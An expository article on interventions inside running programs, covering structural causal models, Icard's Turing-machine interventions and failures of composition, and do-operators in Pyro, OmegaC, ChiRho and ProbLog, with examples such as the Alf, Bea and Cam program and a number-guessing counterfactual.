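# Interventions on Variables Inside Running Programs, and Whether They Extend to What a Function Returns

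## Programs, calls and interventions

An intervention on a running program sets one of the program's variables to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. The altered program still runs and gives a result, so one can find out exactly what would have come out if a number had been 10 by setting it to 10 and letting the program continue. Software testers intervene on programs to provoke failures, and researchers who study neural networks overwrite values inside a network to find out which of them its output depends on. It is much less clear whether anyone can do the same to the value of a function, such as the square of three, everywhere a system computes it.

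### Programs, variables and calls

A program is a text of instructions in a programming language, called its source code. The text does nothing by itself. *Interpreting Computer Programs*, a chapter of the online textbook *Composing Programs*, explains that in Python a second program, the interpreter, has to carry out the instructions. A run is one execution of the program from start to finish. One can tamper with a program either by editing its source code before the run or by leaving the code alone and having the interpreter do something unusual when it reaches a particular line. The two methods often have the same effect.

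A variable is a name with a value attached. In Python, the line `radius = 10` attaches 10 to the name `radius`. As Composing Programs' *Elements of Programming* points out, the interpreter has to keep a memory of such pairings so that later lines can use the name in place of the number. The equals sign is an instruction to evaluate whatever is on its right and store the result under the name on its left, replacing any value the name already had.

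A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs. Composing Programs' *Defining New Functions* starts with `square(x)`, which multiplies `x` by itself. Writing `square(5)` in a program calls the function. The interpreter runs the function's code with 5 (the argument) as `x` and gives back 25 (the return value). The same chapter then defines `sum_squares(x, y)`, which calls `square` on each input and adds the results. Given 5 and 12, the two calls return 25 and 144, so `sum_squares` returns 169.

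In that example, each call gets a fresh workspace, even when the program has just called the same function, so `x` is 5 in one call to `square` and 12 in the other. The 25 that one call returns has no name unless the calling line stores it in a variable. If it doesn't, the program contains nothing labelled "the square of 5" that anyone could change.

Different code can compute the same function. Instead of multiplying `x` by itself, a program can multiply `x` by `x - 1` and then add `x`. For 3, that gives 3 × 2 + 3 = 9, the same result. *Composing Programs* presents these as two versions of `square` that can't be told apart by their return values alone. Logicians distinguish between a function as a set of input-output pairs, like a lookup table that may be infinitely long, and a function as a rule for getting from the input to the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda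 Calculus* (2012) illustrates the difference with x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1, which are different rules that give the same pairs. It adds that we can't in general decide whether two rules are equal.

A function's table of inputs and outputs can be defined without a rule for computing the outputs. For example, Source Academy, an online edition of a programming textbook, defines the square root of x as the non-negative number y whose square is x. This definition determines every entry in the table but is almost no help in finding one. So "what a function computes" refers to the table, and "how its code computes it" refers to the rule. Programmers use "function" for both, which usually causes no problems.

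### Causal models and interventions

The idea of an intervention comes with a precise theory, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causes and effects in general. Its basic object is the structural causal model: a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from other variables. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, restate Pearl's definition. Every internal variable X has exactly one equation, of the form

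X := f(parents of X, external factors of X),

where the parents are other internal variables and the external factors are things the model leaves unexplained. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations together. The sign := marks a direction. In algebra a = b and b = a are the same statement, but in a structural equation, as Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, emphasises, causation goes from the right-hand side to the left and never back.

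Rückschloß and Weitkämper's example is a road through a field with a sprinkler. It rains whenever it is cloudy, a weather sensor turns the sprinkler on when it is sunny, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet:

- rain := cloudy
- sprinkler := not cloudy
- wet := rain or sprinkler

Cloudiness is external, so the model has one solution for cloudy days and one for sunny days. Suppose that 30% of days are cloudy. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can be certain that the day is sunny, because the sensor runs the sprinkler on sunny days only. This is conditioning on an observation, which means keeping only the cases that fit the observation and working out the answer from them.

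Suppose the passer-by switches the sprinkler on by hand. We represent this by replacing the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler := true" and leaving the other equations unchanged. The sensor's reading no longer affects the sprinkler, and switching the sprinkler on doesn't affect the weather, so the chance of sun is still 70%. In symbols, P(sunny | sprinkler on) = 1, while P(sunny | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.7, where "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention.

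Sjölander writes the contrast as two averages. The conditional average covers only the cases in which the variable has a given value, and divides by their total probability. To get the interventional average, one deletes the variable's equation, substitutes that value in every other equation where the variable appears, and averages over all cases.

That division usually works in the sprinkler model, but it fails for a sunny day with the sprinkler off, because the model gives this combination probability zero. Switching the sprinkler off by hand on a sunny day still works. The equations then give no rain, no sprinkler and a dry road, a state the unaltered model never reaches. In a program without randomness, the same problem with conditioning arises for every value the program computes. If a line yields 9 in every run, it is impossible to condition on its yielding 10, but an intervention that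 sets the value to 10 still gives an answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that many familiar kinds of computation can be treated as causal models once someone has chosen which parts count as variables and what it means to intervene on them. Their basic operation replaces the mechanism that determines a variable with a constant, and the altered model is then run as usual. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, formally defines intervention for Turing machines, the simple abstract computers studied in computability theory. Under this definition, the program runs as usual but can't change the variables being intervened on.

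### Three ways to make three squared equal ten

Let f be the squaring function, f(n) = n × n, and take a program of four lines:

```
x = f(3)
y = f(3) + 1
z = 3 + 3 + 3
c = (x == z)
```

The double equals sign tests for equality in Python, so `c` is either true or false. An ordinary run gives 9, 10, 9 and true.

When the variable `x` is held fixed at 10, the program runs as before, except that attempts to write to `x` have no effect. On the first line, the interpreter calls `f(3)` and gets 9 but fails to store it. On the second line, it calls `f(3)` again in a fresh workspace, gets 9 and puts 10 into `y`, the same value `y` would have had without the intervention. The third line gives 9, and the fourth compares 10 with 9 and yields false. Nobody who knows the language could reasonably dispute that the results are 10, 10, 9 and false.

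The effect of an intervention depends on how the programmer wrote the code. If the second line had been `y = x + 1`, an ordinary run would have given the same four values, but holding `x` at 10 would have changed `y` to 11. In causal-model terms, `x` is a parent of `y` in that version but not in the original. Two programs can therefore compute all the same values in ordinary runs and still give different results under the same intervention.

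An override acts on the function rather than a variable, making it return a chosen value instead of the one its code computes. If every call `f(3)` returns 10, then `x` is 10, `y` is 11, `z` is still 9, and `c` is false. One way to do this in Python is to redefine `f` so that it returns 10 if n is 3 and n × n otherwise, since a new definition replaces the old one with the same name. The result is an ordinary, runnable program, and `f(4)` still returns 16. But the override applies only to calls to `f` with the argument 3, so if the program also had the line `w = 3 * 3`, `w` would be 9.

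Suppose someone wants three squared to be 10 wherever the program computes it. An instance of a function is any place in a larger program or system where that function's value is computed, whether or not the function is called by name there. The third line looks like an instance because it adds three threes, which is a way of computing three squared, even though it never mentions `f`. If `z` is also set to 10, the program gives 10, 11, 10 and true.

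| Change to the program | x | y | z | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | 9 | true |
| Hold `x` at 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | false |
| Override every call `f(3)` with 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 | false |
| Make three squared 10 in every instance | 10 | 11 | 10 | true, if the change can stop there |

The change may not be able to stop there. For `z` to be 10, 3 + 3 + 3 has to be 10. The interpreter computes that sum in two steps, 3 + 3 = 6 and then 6 + 3 = 9, so at least one step has to change, perhaps to 3 + 3 = 7 or 6 + 3 = 10. Either way, there is a new false sum with its own instances elsewhere, and nothing in the four lines determines which one to choose. Leaving the rest of arithmetic unchanged doesn't help, because then 9 = 10, and subtracting 9 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Ordinary logic lets one derive any statement from that, including that `c` is false. Writing 10 directly into `z` and leaving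 addition alone is well defined, but it is only another intervention on a variable, and somebody had to decide beforehand that `z` belonged on the list of variables.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Their designs may differ, but if both work properly and both add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, and someone who has seen one display can be fairly sure of the other. By that standard the route to the answer is irrelevant, and `z` has as good a claim to be an instance as `x` does. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, require a computational model to have a causal reading, with parts on which one can intervene, and they set aside more abstract frameworks that only capture which functions are computable. Three squared, taken as an entry in the multiplication table, is not one of the variables of the four-line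 program, and it has no equation there to delete. The calculator example gives a good reason to expect `x` and `z` to agree, but it doesn't provide a procedure for changing both.

The last line of the program compares `x` with `z`. Whether they would still be equal if three squared were 10 depends on the intervention. Holding `x` fixed and overriding `f` both make them unequal, because each changes one computation and not the other. Only changing the function's value in every instance keeps them equal. Holding a variable fixed is well defined, because the altered program runs and its result gives the answer. To what extent are overriding a function and changing its value in every instance also well defined?

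Decision theorists care whether interventions extend to what a function returns because the agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory chooses by asking what would follow if its own decision function returned something different, both in itself and in any twin that computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such logically impossible suppositions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares two kinds of change to a pair of agents that run identical source code. Changing what the code does in one agent doesn't affect the other's choice, but changing what it does in all cases alters both choices.

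## Holding a variable fixed while a program runs

Holding `x` at 10 in a four-line program takes no theory, but to define the operation for every program, Icard uses Turing machines, because a program in any language can be translated into one. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head over one square at a time. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, an instruction specifies which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. The variables are numbered stretches of the tape. Their values at the start are the input, and their values when the machine halts, if it ever does, are the output.

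An intervention in Icard's sense is a procedure for rewriting code. It takes a program and a list of variables with chosen values, and produces a new program in two steps:

1. At the beginning, add instructions that write the chosen values onto the tape.
2. In front of every original instruction, add a routine that checks whether the head is over a square belonging to one of the chosen variables. If it isn't, the instruction runs as before. If it is, the machine carries out a copy of the instruction that does everything except change the symbol.

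The added routine blocks writes to the variable but not reads, so any later instruction that reads the variable gets the chosen value. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) gives a very small example. A machine reads the first square of its tape and, if it contains a 1, writes a 1 in the second. On a tape of zeros the machine does nothing, but if we hold the first square at 1, it writes a 1 in the second.

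The rewritten program may never produce a result. The loop `while i < 10: i = i + 1` normally stops once `i` reaches 10, but with `i` held at 3 it runs forever, because the machine discards every increase. In that case, there is no answer to what the program would have returned.

The definition also applies only to what is stored on the tape. When the squaring function returns 9, that 9 temporarily occupies some squares of the tape, and one could hold those squares at 10. But if the machine reuses them for its next call, holding them at 10 also replaces that call's result.

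### Alf, Bea and Cam

Icard noticed that this definition breaks a rule that most theories of "what would happen if" assume. In the example, a man called Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. Both would like to help if Alf were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already doing so. When they hear of trouble, each checks whether the other is on the way. If not, each gets ready and eventually goes, without checking again.

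The program has five variables, all 0 at the start. A is 1 if Alf is in trouble. D is 1 if Bea intends to help, and B is 1 if Bea goes. E is 1 if Cam intends to help, and C is 1 if Cam goes.

```
if A == 1 and C == 0: D = 1
if A == 1 and B == 0: E = 1
B = D
C = E
```

| Line | Holding A at 1 | Holding A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 |
| 2 | B is 0, so E becomes 1 | B is 1, so E stays 0 |
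| 3 | B becomes 1 | B is 1 already, and the machine ignores the write |
| 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would stay at home. This violates composition, the rule that if setting A would make both B and C true, then setting A and B together would make C true. The results differ because, in the second column, B is already 1 when the second line reads it. B still ends up as 1 in both columns, and the write that the machine ignores on the third line would have set it to 1 anyway.

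Composition can't fail like this when the answer to a hypothetical question is the solution of a set of equations. Suppose we set A to 1, solve the equations, and find that B and C are both 1. If we then also replace B's equation with B = 1, the old solution still works, because B was already 1 in it and the other equations haven't changed. So if the new set has only one solution, C must still be 1. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* takes composition as an axiom for models with unique solutions. For equations that may have several solutions, its version of composition concerns what is true in at least one of them.

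Composition also holds in the main philosophical alternative to equations, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis and looks at the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. If Bea and Cam both go in all the most similar worlds where Alf is in trouble, then those worlds are also the most similar ones where Alf is in trouble and Bea goes, and Cam goes in them. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, call composition a bedrock principle of conditional reasoning. The two approaches differ in other respects. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a subclass of causal models, the "solution-conservative" ones, that Zhang picked out and for which Lewis's axioms hold.

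The four lines of the program can be read as simultaneous equations. With A at 1, D is the opposite of C, E is the opposite of B, B equals D, and C equals E, so B is the opposite of C. The equations have two solutions, and exactly one neighbour goes in each. In the run, however, both go because each looks before the other has moved, and simultaneous equations don't represent the order of events.

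### Putting times on the variables

An obvious reply is that the example uses one sentence for two claims. "Bea is going" could mean that Bea is already on the way when Cam looks (B₀) or that Bea goes in the end (B₁). If Alf were in trouble, B₁ would be true and Cam would go. If we add B₁ to the supposition, Cam would still go, having looked earlier. Adding B₀ instead would keep Cam at home, but Alf's being in trouble wouldn't have made B₀ true, so composition doesn't apply.

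This repair works for programs in general. Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, define causal models in which every variable has a value at each step, and its equation computes that value from the values one step earlier. An intervention sets a variable to a given value at a given step. They prove that such models, with infinitely many variables to represent the tape, can simulate any Turing machine step by step. In the deterministic case, the value of each variable at a given step depends only on values at earlier steps, so the equations have exactly one solution and composition holds.

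However, a finite list of dated interventions can't do everything that Icard's definition can. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a variable whose equation yields 1 at every step, whatever came before. Dated interventions can hold it at 0 for the first million steps, but it goes back to 1 at the next step. Keeping it at 0 forever requires changing the equation itself. They call this a structure intervention and compare it to a software patch, whereas an ordinary dated intervention is more like a stray particle flipping a bit in memory.

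Dates also make some causal questions decidable, meaning that a procedure can always answer them correctly. To determine whether one value at a given step caused another value at a given later step, one only has to run the alternatives up to the later step. Whether something would *ever* happen is not decidable in general, because that includes the question of whether a machine ever halts.

Ibeling and Icard accept that assigning times to the variables removes their example. They reply that always requiring times is too strict, since causal models commonly do without them, and that the person asking may not know the order of the program's steps. They imagine a program that generates pictures. Asked for a cityscape, it might produce one with clouds and a blue sky, but asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, it might produce one without clouds. The user sees a failure of composition but has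 no internal steps to assign times to.

The second half of this answer is stronger. Anyone with the source code can number the steps, and then the only disagreement left is over what "if Bea were going" means. There may be no way to make the distinction if one can only run the program and observe it.

### Checking whether a variable is held

The Alf program reads B before it writes B, which might look like a quirk of one example. But a program can also check directly whether someone is holding one of its variables, by trying to change it. Ibeling and Icard use code along these lines, where `x` is either true or false:

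```
old = x
x = not x
held = (x == old)
x = not x
```

Suppose `x` starts as true. In an ordinary run, the second line makes `x` false, so `held` is false, and the last line makes `x` true again. If we hold `x` at true, neither write has any effect, so `x` is still unchanged at the third line and `held` is true.

In both runs `x` is true at the start and at the end. Holding it at the value it was going to have anyway changed another variable. Without the intervention, `x` is true and `held` is false, but if we set `x` to true, `held` would be true. Composition therefore fails even in its simplest form, with nothing else supposed.

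Indexing the variables by time step explains this case too. In the ordinary run, `x` goes from true to false and back to true, and Icard's intervention removes the false value in the middle. If we instead hold `x` at whatever value it actually had at each step, the program runs as before. So "holding a variable at its actual value" is ambiguous when the variable has had more than one value, and Icard's definition compares only the final values.

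Such code is a nuisance for anyone who uses interventions to find out what depends on what. The intervened program still produces a definite result, but `held` changes because we are holding `x`, and it would change in the same way if we held `x` at false.

### What is left of the logic

If composition goes, what can one still rely on when reasoning about programs under intervention? Ibeling and Icard write [α]β for "if α were held true throughout, β would be true at the end". More exactly, β is true at the end of every halting run of the altered program. If the altered program never halts, [α]β counts as true for any β at all. They also write ⟨α⟩β when at least one halting run ends with β true. Besides ordinary propositional logic, only three principles hold for all programs:

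- [α]α. Variables keep the values at which someone holds them.
- If [α](β → γ) and [α]β, then [α]γ. Anything that follows from the results by an "if ... then" that is itself among the results is a result too.
- If β logically implies β′, then [α]β implies [α]β′.

Two more implications hold for narrower classes of program. A deterministic program has at most one halting run, so ⟨α⟩β implies [α]β. If a program halts under every intervention, [α]β implies ⟨α⟩β.

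Ibeling and Icard prove that these lists are complete, so any general principle that can't be derived from them is false of some program in the class. Their proof depends on the trick with `held`. Given any finite collection of conditionals that is consistent with the axioms, for instance "holding A gives B and C" and "holding A and B gives not-C", one can write a program that makes them all true. The program tests whether each variable is being held, identifies which intervention is in force, and writes the required result. It is a lookup table with one entry for each intervention, and the entries can be unrelated.

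This also explains why checking a conditional against a given program is harder than deciding whether any program satisfies a whole list of conditionals. The first problem is a relative of the halting problem, and no procedure can decide in every case whether a given program would halt with β true if one held α true. The second is decidable because one needs to search only small lookup-table programs, whose behaviour under each intervention is easy to read off their code. It is NP-complete, so it is as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Halpern had already found the same level of difficulty for equation models without feedback.

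Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, arrived at something similar while seeking causal models of systems that change continuously. Ordinary structural equations run into trouble with such systems, so their generalised models instead list the possible outcomes of each permitted intervention directly. The only constraint is that a variable set by an intervention keeps that value. Halpern and Peters (2021), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, show that a subsystem of Halpern's axioms is complete for these models when there are finitely many variables and values.

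A program under intervention is much like one of these tables, except that it has to compute the entries. Ibeling and Icard illustrate the difference with a function g on the whole numbers that no program can compute, where g(n) never equals n. For each n, there is a statement "if variable n were held at 1, then variable g(n) would be 1 and all the rest would be 0". For any finite number of these statements, some program makes them true, but no program makes all of them true, because one could then compute g(n) by holding variable n at 1 and looking for the other variable that came out as 1.

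### Direct causes in a program

Interventions also let us define what causes what inside a program. In Icard's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if two interventions that hold every variable except Y, and differ only in the value they give X, can lead to different values of Y. In the Alf program, A is a direct cause of D and E. It isn't a direct cause of B, because when D is held fixed, changing A doesn't change what the third line puts into B. The other direct causal links are from B to E, E to C, C to D and D to B. They form a loop, which ordinary structural equations without feedback don't allow.

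For a program this short, one can read the arrows off the code. In general, one can only confirm them. If X is a direct cause of Y, a search through all pairs of interventions will eventually find a pair that shows it, provided the search advances all the runs a little at a time so that it doesn't get stuck in one that never halts. Otherwise the search may go on forever, so the question is what logicians call semi-decidable.

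Icard shows that no method can always detect the absence of a direct cause. For any program P, we can build another that runs P on the value of X and writes the result into Y. Then X is a direct cause of Y exactly when P's output varies with its input. A procedure that always detected the absence of a direct cause could therefore also detect whether an arbitrary program computes a constant function, which no procedure can do.

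Icard proves that every computably enumerable graph between the variables is the causal graph of some program. A graph is computably enumerable if some program can list its arrows one by one, even if the list never ends. The program in the proof looks for two variables with non-zero values, uses one of those values to choose a direction, and searches the list for an arrow between the two variables in that direction. If it finds the arrow, it copies a value along it. If the arrow isn't in the list, the program never halts and no value changes. Both results carry over to programs that toss coins, if we consider the probabilities of Y's values instead of the values themselves.

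### Machines that obey composition

So most of the familiar logic of causes doesn't hold for programs in general. In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) asked which programs it does hold for. They were interested in models with no fixed limit on the number of variables, such as a model of a radar screen on which an unknown number of aircraft produce identical blips.

The first step is to give the machine a separate work tape for its calculations and forbid it to erase or rewrite anything on the tape that holds the variables. Each variable then gets a value at most once, so the machine can no longer test for interference by flipping a value and flipping it back. It could still look at a square before writing on it and behave differently if it found something there, because a square that nobody is holding fixed is blank until the machine writes on it.

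Ibeling and Icard therefore add a second condition, which they call being functional. If an intervention leads to certain final values, also holding other variables at those values must not change the outcome. Third, the machine must be monotone, meaning that there is a computable way to assign each variable a time so that variables influence only later ones. X influences Y if holding X at a different value changes Y, possibly with other variables also held fixed. Finally, the machine must give every variable a value under every computable intervention.

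The functional condition is almost the same as composition, so it's no surprise that composition holds again. A more informative result is the theorem that these machines are equivalent to structural equation models whose equations are computable and refer only to earlier variables. For every machine of this kind, there is such a model that gives the same result under every computable intervention, and vice versa.

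The proof shows how to turn equations into a machine and a machine into equations. To turn equations into a machine, one writes a routine that computes a variable from its equation, first calling itself for any earlier variable whose value it needs. The routine leaves a variable unchanged if it already has a value. To turn a machine into equations, one takes a variable X, holds all the others at some set of values, and runs the machine until it writes X. Doing this for every set of values gives X as a function of the other variables, which is X's equation.

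For these machines, the complete logic consists of the principles that hold for all deterministic, always-halting programs, plus composition and a rule against circles of influence. Satisfiability is still NP-complete. According to Ibeling and Icard, this logic contains all the principles about counterfactuals that Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm uses to determine whether the effects of interventions can be calculated from observational data. The class of machines is fairly broad and includes feedforward neural networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, and programs in common probabilistic programming languages, some of which have a built-in intervention command.

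The Alf program isn't in the class, because its influences form a loop, and neither is the program that flips `x` back and forth. But the four-line program that computes three squared is well behaved in this sense. It writes each variable once, and holding `x` at 9 changes nothing. If we extract its equations by holding all the variables but one, we get x := 9, y := 10, z := 9 and c := (x == z). The first three are separate constants, with no common parent we could set to change all three.

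## Intervention commands in probabilistic programming languages

A probabilistic program makes random draws, and one can condition its results on observations. Birch's *Programmatic models* gives a rainfall model as an example. The program draws a temperature and then tosses a weighted coin that gives rain nine times out of ten. On a dry day the rainfall is 0. On a wet day the program draws the number of millimetres from a distribution that depends on the temperature. The temperature therefore affects the rainfall only in runs where it rains. *Causal Graphs vs. Causal Programs* focuses on programs like this, in which a variable can have different parents from one run to the next.

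Several of these languages have a built-in intervention command, usually `do`, after Pearl's notation. They differ mainly in what the command can reach.

### Naming the random draws

In Pyro, a probabilistic language built on Python, users intervene on a random draw by specifying its name. The line `z = pyro.sample("z", Normal(x, 1))` draws a number from a normal distribution centred on `x` and names the draw "z". To set this draw to 1 without editing the source code, the user passes the model, the name and the value to `do`. When the altered model runs, Pyro checks the name of each draw and, if it matches, returns 1 instead of a random number.

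*Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (Witty, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) implements interventions by editing a model's source code. Its `do` replaces every line that assigns a value to the chosen variable. In the paper's example, a student's skill influences `b`, the student's belief in their own ability. To model a hypothetical pill that fixes this belief at 5, `do` replaces the line that draws `b` at random with `b = 5`. A milder edit models encouragement from an advisor by adding 3 to the centre of the distribution, leaving the influence of skill in place. The modelling language has no loops, so every variable has its own line to edit.

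Pyro's `do` returns the chosen value, but unlike Pearl's, it also makes a fresh random draw under the variable's old name. Nothing else in the program uses this draw, but it lets one ask what the variable would have been without the intervention. If the variable is the dose a patient chooses, for instance, one can ask how patients who would have chosen a low dose would do on a high one. A thread on Pyro's forum, *Posterior Predictive of Interventional Distributions (do operator)*, explains how to get Pearl's version back by hiding the unused draw.

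Names matter more once a program can create variables while it runs. Another forum thread, *What happens if I don't pass new names to pyro.sample?*, quotes a function from Pyro's tutorial that tosses a coin until it comes up heads and returns the number of tails. The function calls itself after each tail and names the tosses x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on. With a fair coin, it returns 1 on average.

Suppose we set x_2 to heads. If the run gets as far as the third toss, it stops there, so the result can't be more than 2, and the average falls to 0.75. If the first toss is heads, there is no x_2 and the intervention does nothing. Setting x_0 to tails raises the average to 2, because every altered run now contains an x_1, which half of the ordinary runs never create.

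The person who started the thread asked why the names had to differ, since the function works just as well if every toss is named "x". The names don't affect a program's ordinary results, but they determine whether an intervention changes one toss or all of them. If every toss were named "x", Pyro would apply an intervention on "x" to all of them. Setting it to heads would always give 0, and setting it to tails would make the function call itself forever. The name in the intervention must also match the name in the program exactly, since Pyro ignores an intervention on a misspelled name, just as it ignores one on a toss that never happens.

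### Redefining a variable after the program has used it

Pyro's `do` can intervene only on random draws. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) introduced OmegaC, a language that can intervene on any variable in scope, meaning any variable the program could refer to by name at that point. OmegaC's intervention command is part of the program and can come long after the variable's definition, which creates a difficulty that Icard's tape-level definition avoids by setting the chosen values before the run starts.

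The difficulty shows up in a program of three lines:

```
let x = 0 in
let y = x + 1 in
y + (y | do(x → -1))
```

The last line adds the ordinary value of `y` to the value `y` would have had if `x` had been −1. The answer should be 1 + 0 = 1.

Most languages use eager evaluation, so they compute a variable's value as soon as they reach its definition. By the third line, an eager interpreter has stored 0 for `x` and 1 for `y`. It can change `x` to −1, but the stored 1 no longer depends on `x`, and the sum is 2.

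OmegaC uses lazy evaluation, which puts off the calculation until the program needs the value. For each variable, the interpreter stores the defining expression together with an environment, a record of what the other names meant when the program defined it. For `y`, it stores the expression `x + 1` and the information that `x` is 0. The third line then goes as follows:

1. For the `y` on the left, the interpreter looks up `x + 1`, finds that `x` is 0 in the stored environment, and gets 1.
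2. For the `do` expression, it copies the current environment.
3. In the copy, it replaces the definition of `x` with −1 everywhere, including in the environment stored with `y`.
4. It evaluates `y` in the altered copy and gets −1 + 1 = 0.
5. It adds 1 and 0.

Tavares and colleagues call the replacement in step 3 retroactive updating. The interpreter must apply it to every nested environment. If it changed only the outermost entry for `x`, `y` would still be evaluated in its own stored environment, where `x` is 0, and would return 1. If another variable depended on `y`, the interpreter would also have to update the environment stored with that variable and the environments inside it. The original environment doesn't change, so any later use of `y` outside the `do` expression still gives 1.

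The variable can also be the name of a function. The four-line program from the first section calls `f` in `x = f(3)` and `y = f(3) + 1`. In OmegaC, one can define all its variables and then ask what they would have been if `f` had returned 10 for the input 3. The interpreter replaces `f` in the environments stored with `x` and `y`, which gives the same results as the override in the first section. Unlike with the override, the program can do this after it has used `f`, and can still use the original `f` elsewhere.

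The replacement can be a constant or an expression, and the expression can refer to the variable's old value. In one of Tavares and colleagues' examples, rifleman A has a calmness between 0 and 1 and fires out of nervousness if his calmness is below 0.3. The intervention `do(C → C * 1.2)` makes A 20% calmer, which lowers the chance of a nervous shot from 0.3 to 0.25. Another intervention is meant to stop A from firing but fails with a given probability.

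### Given that the player lost

Tavares and colleagues built OmegaC to answer counterfactual questions, which combine an observation of what happened with a hypothetical intervention. In their example, a player picks a number, the computer then draws one at random from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. The player picked 1 and lost, and the counterfactual question is what would have happened if the player had picked 4.

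Losing with a 1 means the computer drew 3, 4, 5 or 6, each equally likely. A 4 would have won against 3, 4 and 5 and lost against 6, so the chance that it would have won is 3/4. For a new game, about which we know nothing, the chance of winning with a 4 is only 3/7.

To get 3/4, the program has to apply the observation to the actual game and the intervention to the imagined one, while using the same random number in both. OmegaC makes this easy by treating every random variable as a function of a single input, ω, which contains all the randomness. The result of the actual game is a function of ω, and the result with a 4 is another function of the same ω. Conditioning discards every ω for which the player would have won the actual game. Tavares and colleagues apply the same pattern to a simulated road accident. They condition on a frame of camera footage and on the crash, then reduce the car's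 speed to the limit, and find that the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian.

Pyro users normally answer counterfactual questions by using the evidence to estimate the program's random draws, building a second model that contains the intervention, and running it on those estimates. *MultiVerse* (2019), which presents a competing system, criticizes this approach for requiring redundant code and multiple models.

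Sharing the randomness is harder when the altered run makes different draws. Suppose a simulated shop uses five random numbers for what five customers buy and a sixth for the weather. If ω is a numbered list and we reduce the customers to four, the fifth number, which used to determine a purchase, now determines the weather. Tavares and colleagues avoid this mismatch in OmegaC by identifying each draw by its place in the source code and how many times the run has already reached that place, so the weather keeps its number. But if the second customer stays at home instead of the fifth, the third customer becomes the second to reach the purchase line and gets the second customer's number. To prevent this, the programmer would have to label the draws by customer.

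Even for a single random draw, the counterfactual can depend on how the programmer writes the model. ChiRho, a library that the research organisation Basis built on Pyro, runs the actual and altered versions of a model side by side. Basis' *Design Notes* warns that the two versions may draw separate random noise. Suppose that `y` comes from a normal distribution centred on `a`, and that `y` was 2 when `a` was 0. If the program draws `y` directly, ChiRho by default works out what `y` would have been had `a` been 1 by making a new draw around 1. But if the program draws noise around 0 and adds `a` to it, the noise was 2, so `y` would have been exactly 3. The two ways of writing the model give the same probabilities for `y` under every value of `a` and differ only in the counterfactual.

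### Counterfactuals in ProbLog

A program in the logic programming language ProbLog consists of rules, such as "the road is wet if it rains", and facts that hold with given probabilities. In *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023) intervene on a variable by deleting every rule whose conclusion is that variable. To make the variable true, they also add it as a fact.

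Kiesel and colleagues use a version of the sprinkler example in which the sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, when the chance of rain is 0.1. Suppose we observe that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery, and we want the probability that the road would be slippery if the sprinkler were off. The probability is 0.1, because only rain could then make the road wet. We can't compute this by deleting the sprinkler's rule and then conditioning on the sprinkler being on, because without its rule the sprinkler is never on. Kiesel and colleagues therefore duplicate the rules, applying the evidence to one copy and the intervention to the other, while both copies share the same random facts. The method requires the rules to have exactly one solution under every intervention, which is guaranteed if no variable depends on itself through a chain of rules.

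Duplication makes programs larger and slower. In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, Habib, Belle and He (2026) keep a single copy, delete the rules for the intervened variable, and put the chosen value into the rules that use that variable. They tested both methods on randomly generated programs about walking through a network with traps. Each program had up to five observations and five interventions. The new method took about 65% as long as duplication on average.

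However, Habib and colleagues' procedure for answering a query applies the evidence to the altered program. In the guessing game, that would keep only the random numbers for which a *4* loses, so the chance of winning would be 0 instead of 3/4. In the sprinkler example, the evidence would again be impossible. Their correctness proof, though, uses a separate, unaltered copy of the program for the evidence. The 35% saving is therefore reliable only when the intervention can't affect anything that has been observed.

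### Equivalent code that responds differently

Tavares and colleagues also ask whether `do` adds anything to a language or is only a convenient abbreviation. A macro is an abbreviation that the language expands on the spot, such as `unless` for `if not`. They prove that `do` can't be one. The proof uses two expressions, which look like this in Python:

```
def later(f):
    return lambda x: f(0)

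def now(f):
    a = f(0)
    return lambda x: a
```

The keyword `lambda` creates a function without naming it. Both `later` and `now` take a function `f` and return a new function that ignores its input and returns the value of `f(0)`. The function returned by `later` calls `f` every time it is used, while the one returned by `now` reuses the stored result of a single call.

In OmegaC without `do`, a variable never changes after its definition, so `f(0)` has the same value whenever the program computes it. As long as `f` always returns something, replacing `now` with `later` doesn't change the results of any larger program.

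With `do`, the functions returned by `later` and `now` can give different results. Let `p` be a variable, and let `f` be a function that returns `p` whatever its input. We set `p` to 0 and pass `f` to one of the two expressions. We then call the returned function with `p` set to 1 for that call. The function from `later` looks up `p` when called and returns 1, while the one from `now` returns the 0 it stored earlier.

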